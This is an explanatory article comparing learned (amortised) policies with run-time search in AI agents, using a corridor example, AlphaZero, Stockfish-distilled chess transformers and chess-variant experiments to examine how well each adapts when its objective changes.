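# Learned policies versus run-time search, and whether either can be given a new goal

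## What is the difference between searching for an answer and having learned it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its situation and chooses what to do next. Some agents use explicit search, which means that each time they face a choice, they generate options, predict where each one leads and take the one whose outcome scores best. Others use an amortised policy, a neural network that maps the situation directly to a choice. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, which training has already set so that the network produces good choices. The term "amortised" comes from the idea of spreading a cost over many uses. Here, the computation done in training is spread over the choices the network makes later.

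A traditional chess program examines millions of positions before it moves, while a trained network can process the board once and output a move. Both may play well, but they can behave very differently when somebody changes what counts as success, because they differ in what they store and what they compute for each move.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. The environment's *dynamics* determine which state follows. After each action the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule or network that maps each state to an action.

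In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and moves one cell left or right at each step. Cells 1 and 5 are terminal, meaning that entering either ends the run. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. A discount factor γ of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 on the second move and as 0.9³, or 0.729, on the fourth.

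A *value function* estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a state, or from taking a given action in it, under one particular objective. (An objective is whatever a system's options are scored against, so a reward function is one example and a written instruction is another.) When the dynamics contain no chance, the best achievable values obey a simple pair of equations, in which s′ is the state that action a leads to:

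$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Working backwards from the reward gives cell 4 a value of 1, cell 3 a value of 0.9 and cell 2 a value of 0.81. The terminal cells have a value of 0, since nothing follows them. Moving right from cell 3 is therefore worth 0.9. Moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the agent would have to turn round and come back. An agent that has stored these two numbers only needs to pick the larger one. It doesn't need a map of the corridor, and it can't tell from the numbers that they came from a reward in cell 5.

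### How search works

Search requires a way to predict the result of an action. In chess, the rules provide this. Elsewhere, the agent may need a learned predictor, called a *world model*. In the corridor, a full planner simulates each sequence of moves in its model, adds up the discounted rewards, and takes the first step of the sequence with the highest total.

Games add an opponent, and the classical method for dealing with one is *minimax*, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the searching player. Suppose that move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5, and that move B allows replies leading to +1 and 0. Minimax rates A at −5 and B at 0, so it picks B, although A has the best single outcome. The program applies the same reasoning at every level of the tree of possible moves. With about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position,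 two moves by each side already produce some 1.5 million lines of play. Practical programs therefore stop at some depth and estimate the value of the positions there, known as the *leaves*.

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows its tree unevenly, spending more effort where results look promising. Each round starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, favouring those that have done well but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position, plays the game out from there using a quick rule, such as choosing moves at random, and uses the result to update the average for each move along the path. When time runs out, the program commonly plays the move it has tried most often, then repeats the whole procedure for the next position.

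### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge described the difference as one between *direct* and *amortised* optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimiser solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. An amortised optimiser solves one large problem in advance by fitting a single set of network weights to a dataset of solved cases, and afterwards only evaluates the network. Millidge expected the two to have different safety properties.

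Both of his formulas come from Bayesian statistics, where the "answer" to an input x is a probability distribution over some unknown quantity θ. The direct version is

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(\theta;x)\ \|\ p(x,\theta)\,\big]$$

Here "arg min" means "the value that makes the following expression smallest", and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximation q lies from the model p. The amortised version is

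$$\theta^*_{\text{amortised}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\,L(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\,\big]$$

where D is a dataset of inputs paired with their solutions θ*, f is a network with weights φ, L is a penalty for wrong outputs and 𝔼 denotes an average.

A reader questioned this notation in the comments, mostly with good reason. The direct formula uses θ both for the unknown quantity that q describes and for the variable of the minimisation. This cannot work, because calculating the divergence averages over θ and leaves nothing to minimise. The minimisation has to run over the parameters of q, which the reader proposed calling ψ. The reader also thought that the joint distribution p(x, θ) should be p(θ | x), the distribution of θ given x. This objection matters less because, for a fixed x, the two differ only by a factor that does not depend on q, so the same q minimises both expressions.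 The amortised formula contains a more obvious mistake, since minimising over φ gives a set of weights but the left-hand side labels the result θ*.

The idea survives all this, and the notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, expresses it more cleanly. Let x be the situation, y a candidate answer and f(y; x) the objective, with lower scores being better. Then

$$\text{direct:}\quad y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

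$$\text{amortised:}\quad \hat\phi \in \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(y^\star(x),\, \hat y_\phi(x)\big)\big], \quad \text{then answer } \hat y_{\hat\phi}(x)$$

The direct formula uses the objective f at the moment of choice. In the amortised formula, f determines the solved cases y*, which determine the weights, and after training only the weights remain in use. Amos calls a model *fully amortised* if it does not access the objective when it answers, and *semi-amortised* if it does, usually over several steps of refinement.

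Amos also describes training without solved cases, which adjusts the weights until the network's own outputs score well under f. Much of reinforcement learning works this way. Millidge's formula uses a dataset of solutions, so it is narrower than the practice he applied it to. With or without solved cases, the weights reflect the f used during training, so the difference matters little when the objective changes.

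The attraction of amortisation is speed. In one of Amos's examples, a network that compresses images of handwritten digits, the amortised component handles a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. (Amos gives the ratio as 25,000; the rounded times imply 20,000.)

One way round the problem of a buried objective is to include a description of the goal, such as a location to reach, in the input x, since f depends on x. A fully amortised network may then handle a new goal perfectly well without searching, provided that training covered enough goals of that type.

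Millidge also compared the two in the limit of unlimited computation. A direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would reach only the best possible description of its dataset. One commenter replied that this assumes a fixed dataset. A developer with unlimited computation could generate more data, and the amortised system would absorb whatever that data contained. The reply seems right, and it matters in practice because developers do use search to produce training data. But that data still consists of good answers to the objective the search was using.

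### Why most systems are hybrids

The two methods have complementary strengths. Given enough computation, tree search can play chess from the rules alone, whereas an amortised player has to learn from a very large number of games. But Conjecture points out in its post that search needs far more computation when there are many possible states and actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent cannot observe everything relevant. Millidge adds in the comments that small errors in predicting the outcome of each step compound, so the predictions behind a long plan soon bear almost no relation to what actually happens. Practical planners therefore tend to look a limited distance ahead, take one step and plan again.

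The usual solution is a hybrid, in which learned components guide the search. A learned policy suggests which moves to examine, and a learned value function scores the leaves so that the search need not continue to the end. AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human players at Go, worked this way. *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a later summary of Millidge's post, notes that search can also improve the data on which the network trains. The summary favours treating direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum.

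Research on human and animal decision-making has a name for the basic hybrid, "plan-until-habit". Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, write the value of a path that the agent has simulated for two steps as

$$V = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V_{\text{stored}}(s')$$

The agent predicts the two rewards r₁ and r₂ with its model and uses a stored estimate for everything after s′, the state it expects to reach. Simulating one more step replaces part of the stored estimate with a predicted reward and reduces the weight on the remainder from γ² to γ³. An agent that simulates no steps acts only on stored values, and one that simulates to the end is a pure planner. The proposed agent looks further ahead only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time spent.

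How much stored knowledge is one step of computation worth? Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, give a precise answer for a simple setting. Their system stores the solutions to M example problems. Given a new problem, it looks up the nearest stored one, starts from that solution and improves it with K steps of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a short distance in the direction that lowers the score. Setting K to zero gives full amortisation. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones, whose score has a single, clearly curved minimum), the number of stored solutions that suffices for an error of at most ε is, up to constants,

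$$M \approx \left(\frac{\rho^K}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

where ρ is a number below 1 that reflects how quickly the steps converge, and d is the number of dimensions along which the problems differ. If ρ is 0.5 and d is 2, each extra step at run time cuts this figure to a quarter. The exponent also implies that stored solutions become expensive quickly as problems vary in more ways, and a changeable goal is one more way for them to vary. Pan and colleagues prove their results for convex problems and nearest-neighbour lookup, so the formula says nothing definite about neural networks, which may generalise between examples much better than a lookup does. It does show that stored answers and run-time steps can substitute for each other by degrees.

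A commenter on Conjecture's post described a more familiar case, involving language models. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. The developer can have the language model generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores to train the language model so that a single answer tends to score well. Both methods optimize for the same objective, the first at run time and the second during training.

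It is not always obvious from the outside whether a system is searching for an answer or has learned it. Another commenter under the summary noted that a language model that always outputs its most probable next word is also picking a maximum, and asked how this differs from direct optimisation. A reasonable answer is that the model maximises a number produced by its own weights, and changing the objective does not change that number. It is harder to tell whether a network is searching internally. Millidge doubted that a network with a fixed number of layers could carry out powerful search, but a commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires. Looking for a search loop in the program code is therefore an unreliable way to classify a system, and it is more informative to change the objective and observe what happens.

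### Retargeting and its costs

Psychologists have used a similar test on animals for decades. A rat that presses a lever because it wants the food looks much like one that presses from habit. The *devaluation test* separates them by making the outcome worthless and checking whether behaviour changes at once. In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, no longer delivering pellets, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though they had never felt sick after pressing it. The common interpretation is that they combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad, which amounts to a short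 piece of planning.

Adams later found that rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing after devaluation, whereas rats that had made only 100 cut back sharply. This suggests that practice had turned a planned action into a stored one. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of such experiments on animals and people, notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Newer versions of the test devalue the food by letting animals eat their fill of it, rather than by using poison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, experimenters let mice fill up on one of two flavours of a liquid food before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for than after filling up on the other.

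The engineering counterpart is *retargeting*, which means changing a system's objective while the environment's dynamics stay the same. Moving the reward in the corridor is retargeting, but building a wall across cell 2 is not, because the wall changes where actions lead. *Retargetability* is how well the system performs on the new objective for a given amount of resources, which can be of several kinds.

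A system can act on a new goal immediately if it takes the goal as an ordinary input and already handles goals of that type. A planner needs a new reward function, which may be trivial to write ("1 for entering cell 1") or very hard ("1 for a fair settlement"). A hybrid may need more computation because it has to search further. Other systems need more data, such as attempts at the new task or demonstrations of it. Finally, some need new weights, which means retraining or editing the network. A system often needs several of these together, since data is usually collected in order to change the weights.

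Researchers call a result *zero-shot* when the system performs a new task without any further interaction with the environment on that task. The system may still have been retrained. An agent with a world model can generate imaginary experience of the new task and retrain its policy on it, which is called training in imagination. This takes no new data from the environment, but it uses computation and produces new weights. Other zero-shot agents can act on the new goal immediately, without retraining.

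### Moving the reward in the corridor

Next, the reward moves from cell 5 to cell 1, and nothing else changes. The best first move from the starting position, cell 3, is now left. We assume that any agent that searches receives the new reward function and that nobody updates the stored values. The results for four agents are as follows.

| Agent | Value of moving right | Value of moving left | First move |
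|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 0.9 | 0.729 | right |
| One-step search, old leaf values | 0.9 | 0.729 | right |
| Two-step search, old leaf values | 0.729 | 0.9 | left |
| Full planner | 0.729 | 0.9 | left |

The stored table fails because its numbers describe the old reward. The one-step search also fails, even though it has the correct new reward function. A single step from cell 3 leads to cell 2 or cell 4, and neither carries a reward, so the new function adds 0 to both options. The choice therefore depends only on the old leaf values, which favor cell 4 (0.9 × 1) over cell 2 (0.9 × 0.81).

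In a two-step search, the sequence left–left enters cell 1, collects the reward and scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The sequence right–right scores 0 because cell 5 no longer gives a reward. The best other sequence that starts to the right goes to cell 4 and back to cell 3, where the old value of 0.9 applies, for a total of 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729. This equals the true value of moving right under the new objective only because the corridor is symmetrical, so cell 3 has the same value under both objectives.

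The one-step agent moves right from cell 3 to cell 4, where its search now reaches cell 5 and correctly finds no reward there. Going back to cell 3 looks better, at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it goes back. In cell 3, the old leaf values make moving right look better again, so the agent shuttles between cells 3 and 4 forever. An agent following the stored table at least reaches cell 5 and stops. A partly retargeted system can therefore serve neither the old objective nor the new one.

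A hybrid can pursue a new goal only where it searches far enough to find the new reward before relying on values learned for the old one. In a longer corridor, with each end n cells from the start, the agent heads for the old reward unless it searches at least n steps. Searching that deep may take little computation in a corridor, where each cell offers two moves, but be infeasible in a game that offers 35 moves per turn.

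Searching deeper is also not enough if the old values decide where the search looks. The two-step agent succeeded because it tried both directions. If it had spent its steps only on the move with the higher stored value, it would never have examined cell 2. Sezener and colleagues simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with the goal in one corner. Without experience, the agent searched almost evenly in all directions. Once it had learned rough values from ten sample runs per cell, it concentrated its search on the region towards the goal. This saves effort as long as the goal stays where it is. If the goal moved to the opposite corner, the same values would presumably direct the search away from it.

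## How much of a search can a network absorb?

The corridor is small enough for a table to hold the exact value of every cell, but chess has so many positions that almost every game soon reaches one nobody has played before, so stored answers help only if they generalise. Researchers have measured how well stored answers generalise in chess, which suits the purpose because strong search programs are available to copy and Elo ratings put players with and without search on one scale. By the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%.

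### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Given a position s, its single neural network outputs a probability for each move, written together as **p**, and a value v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training cycle that begins with search. In each position the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, with **p** suggesting which moves to examine and v scoring the leaves. The search returns a distribution **π** based on how many visits each move received. The program draws its move from **π**, finishes the game, and records the result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

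$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls v towards the actual result, the second pulls **p** towards **π**, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search spends 20%, 70% and 10% of its visits on them. The second term is then 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training moves them in that direction, so the network comes to give the second move the highest probability before any search begins. The next search starts from these better probabilities, so it gets further with the same number of simulations and gives the network a better target.

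The objective enters through z, because the rules of chess decide who won. It also enters through **π**, because the search uses v and the finished games it finds in its tree. Everything the network absorbs is therefore about winning at chess.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to generate games and 64 to train the network, so most of the hardware went into search. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the finished program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

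The loop also works in puzzles with no opponent, where the trained network can sometimes solve problems without search. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) alternated search and learning on Blocksworld, in which an agent restacks blocks into a required arrangement. After training on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved problems with 488 blocks without searching. But Blocksworld has a simple general strategy, which is to put every block on the table and build up from there. Chess has no known simple strategy. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, Aichmüller and colleagues note that no perfect general policy exists because the problem is computationally intractable, though a learned value function can still speed up a search.

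### Copying Stockfish

A network can also learn from a search that somebody else built. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of Stockfish they could transfer to a network this way. The DeepMind team downloaded 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion *action-values*, each an estimate of the chance of winning after one move. Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the team converted them with the formula

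$$\text{win \%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{centipawns}}}$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to 59%. The team divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the right bin. The largest network had 270 million weights in 16 layers.

They also compared three things a network could learn from the same games, using smaller networks of 9 million weights. The last two columns give each policy's Elo relative to the weakest policy's, first with equal numbers of games and then with equal numbers of training examples.

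| Target | What the network predicts | How the policy picks a move | Equal games | Equal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | the chance of winning after a given move | highest prediction over all legal moves | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | the chance of winning from a given position | the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest prediction | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | Stockfish's chosen move | the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

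Action-values did best in the first comparison because each position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games yield about 30 times as many examples. Cloning trailed in both comparisons. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because its labels record only the best move and leave out everything Stockfish calculated about the others.

The main results come from the action-value policy, which people usually call "searchless". It still runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. The state-value policy also uses the rules of chess to generate each next position, which makes it a one-step search. But both policies get their numbers from the weights, which have the goal of winning at standard chess built into them. Similarly, the one-step agent in the corridor made a choice that depended on its old leaf values.

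### How close the copy came

The 270-million-weight network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 at blitz, a fast form of chess, against human players, but only 2299 against other programs. The team also ran a tournament between the networks and several engines, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The team tested AlphaZero and Leela as full programs and also tested each output of their networks on its own.

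| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 ms |
| AlphaZero, values only | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, values only | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
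| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (source of the labels) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |

The transformer has clearly learned something general. A puzzle counts as solved only if the transformer finds the whole sequence of moves, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data. But its tournament rating is 412 points below that of the Stockfish setting that produced its labels, so it would be expected to score about 9% of the points against that setting.

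The AlphaZero and Leela rows point the same way. Their networks had trained on the results of tree search, and adding 400 simulations still raised each program by 440 to 480 points over its own value output, and by more over its move probabilities. So the shortfall isn't peculiar to DeepMind's transformer. Nor does avoiding search always save much time. Leela with search takes about twice as long per move as the transformer and is 559 points stronger. (Leela's value output is as slow as its full search because the team evaluated the legal moves one after another.)

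Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the transformer did so much better against humans. Humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on. The two groups rarely meet on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. And programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks "grandmaster", noting that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the label to a Leela network, but the only human games it reports are five wins against one player rated above 2100.

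### Why a gap remains

One possible cause is the fixed number of layers, which made Millidge doubt that a network could carry out powerful search. If layers can carry out steps of a search, more layers should allow a deeper search. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total number of weights constant. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so the benefit levelled off at around 16. But the deeper networks were also narrower, so the levelling off could be due to the narrower layers rather than a limit on useful depth. The results are also noisy, since 4 layers did worse than 2.

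Better labels didn't help much either. When the team gave Stockfish ten times as long for each label, puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%.

The network also drew or even lost some games it had been winning. When Stockfish sees a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the team recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. Mate in three and mate in five therefore have the same training target, and in an overwhelming position many moves can share the top bin. The policy has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another and never deliver checkmate.

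The team's workaround was to consult Stockfish. If the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the policy played whichever of them Stockfish preferred. A second rule checked whether the next move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw, because the network doesn't receive the history of the game. The "searchless" player relied on a search engine to finish some of its wins because the labels showed how likely a win was but not how to make progress towards it. A search can measure that progress directly when it finds that one line reaches mate sooner than another.

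### Stronger networks since then

Some of the gap was due to network design, and later work has narrowed it partly by designing networks for chess. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a transformer with 191 million weights that treats each square as a separate input and learns which squares are related by the way pieces move. They trained it on games that Leela had played against itself using search. In a tournament that fixed the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299, the new network was rated 2466 when it chose moves by predicted value, using about a third as much computation per move as DeepMind's. When it chose by move probability, it was rated 2374 and used less than a fiftieth as much.

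Monroe and colleagues also put the network inside Leela's search, and Leela gained more than 100 points over a version with an older network. A better amortised policy guides search better, so improvements to the player without search also strengthen the searching player it is trying to match.

Comparisons between such networks depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates DeepMind's networks against Stockfish and puts the 136-million-weight version at 2584 and the 270-million-weight version at 2505, although the larger one was stronger in DeepMind's own tournament. It also shows better amortisation replacing search. A network called ChessLFM gains about 310 points from its own search but takes about 30 times as long per move. One of the CHSM8 networks, using a single pass per move, plays about even with ChessLFM when ChessLFM searches.

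Miłosz and colleagues argue that a player that will run without search shouldn't be trained to copy the results of one. A sacrifice that is best for a program that can calculate the follow-up may be a blunder for one that can't. The training games also come from a player with search, so their positions differ from those a weaker, searchless player reaches. To correct both problems, they trained the released Chessformer further by having it play itself without search, with a penalty for dropping moves it had originally rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, its puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength was at most slightly higher.

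Their comparison runs suggest that puzzle scores are a poor measure of how much search a network has absorbed. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo in play. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. Miłosz and colleagues also cite research on a smaller, related network in which middle layers often identified the winning move and the final layer replaced it with a safer one. A network can therefore have absorbed more than its chosen moves show.

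### What it costs to absorb a search

Stockfish's labels took a great deal of computation. At 0.05 seconds each, 15.3 billion action-values require about 765 million seconds, or some 24 years on one processor. The alternative is to run the same search whenever a move is needed, which takes about 1.5 seconds per position. The labels therefore pay for themselves only after

$$\frac{765{,}000{,}000\ \text{s}}{1.5\ \text{s per move}} \approx 510{,}000{,}000\ \text{moves}$$

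This is about 13 million games if a player makes 40 moves in each. The network has to make about as many decisions as there were labelled positions in its training set, because labelling a position takes as long as choosing a move there by search.

Even this estimate favours the network, because it leaves out training, which used 128 specialised processors per large model, and the 57 milliseconds the network needs for each move, which add about 4%. It also counts a second on any processor as equal and leaves out the 412 points of lost strength. Compared with Leela with search, the network plays worse and would save only 59 milliseconds a move, so it would need about 13 billion moves to make up for the time spent computing the labels.

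Amortisation has advantages that don't show up in the total amount of computation. A developer can produce the labels in advance, on many machines at once, and use them to train any number of networks. A player that must reply within a tenth of a second can't use a search that takes 1.5 seconds. But every label estimates the chance of winning at standard chess, so a variant with a different aim would need new labels unless enough of the network's skill carried over.

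Andy Jones measured a more general exchange rate between training and search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He then tested a selection of saved networks on a nine-by-nine board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. At equal strength, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search computation, until the tree had shrunk to a single position. If C is the computation spent on training and t the search computation per move, then for a fixed strength

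$$t \propto C^{-1.18}$$

because the base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18.

This rule implies a way to divide compute between training and search. Total compute over N moves is C + Nt, and setting its derivative with respect to C to zero gives C = 1.18Nt. Reaching a given strength with the least total compute therefore takes 18% more compute for training than for all later search combined. Ten times as many expected moves would justify about 2.9 times as much training and 29% as much search per move. But N counts only the moves made under the objective used in training, so a developer who expects the objective to change soon has fewer moves over which to spread the training compute, and more reason to rely on search.

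Jones was surprised that one could be substituted for the other so easily, because he had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation was that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all possible positions. It isn't clear how well the ratio he found between the two applies to larger problems. Nine-by-nine Hex is small enough for the best of his agents to play almost perfectly, which nobody can do in chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that is evidence only about training, not about how much search it can replace.

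### Copying the procedure instead of the answers

Stockfish computes its evaluations by searching, but a network that learns them does the same amount of computation in easy and difficult positions. Another option is to teach a network to carry out the search itself. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024; presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025) compares two ways of adding search to a language model trained entirely on board games. Given a position and a move, the 2.7-billion-weight model can write out the next position, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each, so it serves as world model, value function and policy.

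In *external planning*, an ordinary program runs the tree search and calls the model whenever it needs a prediction. The model also keeps track of the board, so the search doesn't need a chess engine to apply the rules. The model's rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000, a gain of about 50 points per doubling between 100 and 2,000 simulations. These ratings are on a different scale from those in DeepMind's earlier tournament. The 270-million-weight transformer was rated 2299 there and 2926 here, so only differences between ratings on the same scale are informative.

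In *internal planning*, the model writes out the search as text. Schultz and colleagues built small search trees from Stockfish's evaluations and converted each into a sequence listing the promising moves, the resulting positions and their values, followed by the steps that pass those values back up the tree by minimax. They then trained the model further on a mixture in which these sequences made up 40% of the data. Afterwards it could produce a tree of a requested depth and width in one continuous output and then name its move. The tree had the right shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and playing strength rose with the length of the text. In one example the model first preferred a losing move, then explored its three best candidates one step further and found the only winning move.

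The internal version can spend more computation on a position on request, much as some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, training a network to predict both the next move and a stretch of the future game without building a search tree.

A written search still depends on learned values at its leaves. The minimax step would work with any numbers, but Schultz and colleagues trained their model to supply Stockfish's estimates of who will win. Giving the model another goal would require a new source of values, though the procedure for comparing moves could stay the same.

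## What happens to a searchless chess player when the aim of the game changes?

A network that has learned chess from Stockfish receives only the position as input. The input doesn't specify what counts as winning, because that never varied in training. Researchers can test how much of the network's skill depends on the original aim by having it play a game with a different one.

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports an experiment of this kind. Its detailed results first appeared in October 2025, and the paper was presented at ICML in 2026. The researchers trained a 270-million-weight transformer, with the same architecture as DeepMind's largest, to imitate Stockfish's moves (behavioural cloning) on 525 million positions. The network chooses among 1,968 conceivable moves and has no built-in filter for illegal ones, so it has to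 learn the rules from examples.

Besides standard chess, the network played two variants it had never seen. Chess960 changes only the starting position, shuffling the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 arrangements. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture all of White's pieces, so the network has a new objective only when it plays Black in Horde.

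The researchers ran a six-player tournament in each game. The network's five opponents were Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 4, the weakest of its 21 settings. In Horde, they were the corresponding levels of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants. The network also played on Lichess.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
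| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Tournament place | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Elo relative to the level 0 engine | +341 | +117 | −127 |

### Following the rules

The network almost always moved legally, even in Horde, but rare mistakes add up over a game. If mistakes were independent, the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row would be 97% in standard chess, 77% in Chess960 and 19% in Horde. In Horde, the network moved illegally more often with White's mass of pawns (94.74% legal) than with Black's familiar pieces (97.18% legal).

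In a set of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, the searchless player made only four illegal moves, all involving a pinned piece, which may not expose its own king by moving. The puzzles contained 342 positions with such a piece, so the player had mostly learned this rule as well.

The gap between legal play and good play was clearest on Knights & Rooks, a set of extreme positions the researchers designed to find the network's limits. The network moved legally 90.2% of the time but played Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it matched Stockfish about two-thirds of the time and completely solved 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8% of familiar puzzles. The puzzles were the easier test because each has a single good move and the aim is still to win at chess.

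### Adapting the strategy

The network can lose much of its strength even when the aim of the game stays the same. It was 341 points stronger than the level 0 engine in standard chess, but only 117 points stronger in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. One reason may be that it kept playing openings that are standard in ordinary chess. It advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares in 72% of 959 shuffled starting positions, while Stockfish, which worked out each position afresh, did so in only 28%.

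The network's Lichess rating rose slightly, from 1550 in fast standard chess to 1571 in Chess960. This doesn't show that the shuffle did no harm, because Lichess rates each variant separately, and 1571 is a lower standing among Chess960 players than 1550 is among fast standard players. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffle handicaps them along with the network. That may be true, but the opponents also differed. People were the opponents in 57% of the Chess960 games and only 14% of the standard ones, and the average opponent was rated 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess.

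In Horde the network finished last, though it won some games. The first version of the paper reports 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black, but the second figure appears to be wrong. The paper's results table lists 205 engine wins and no draws in the 250 games the network played as Black, which leaves the network 45 wins. Since 31 and 45 add up to 76, the researchers probably reported the total for both colours as the total for Black. The network's overall score of 15% fits this explanation, because 76 wins in 500 games is 15.2%. The count does not appear in the abstract of the ICML version or in that of *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, another version from 2026.

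The correction weakens the researchers' observation that the network did better with familiar pieces and a new aim than with unfamiliar pieces and the old aim. In the corrected figures, the network still won more often as Black, with the familiar pieces and new aim, than as White (18% of games against 12%). But Black is the easier side to play, and won 613 of the 1,000 games between engines.

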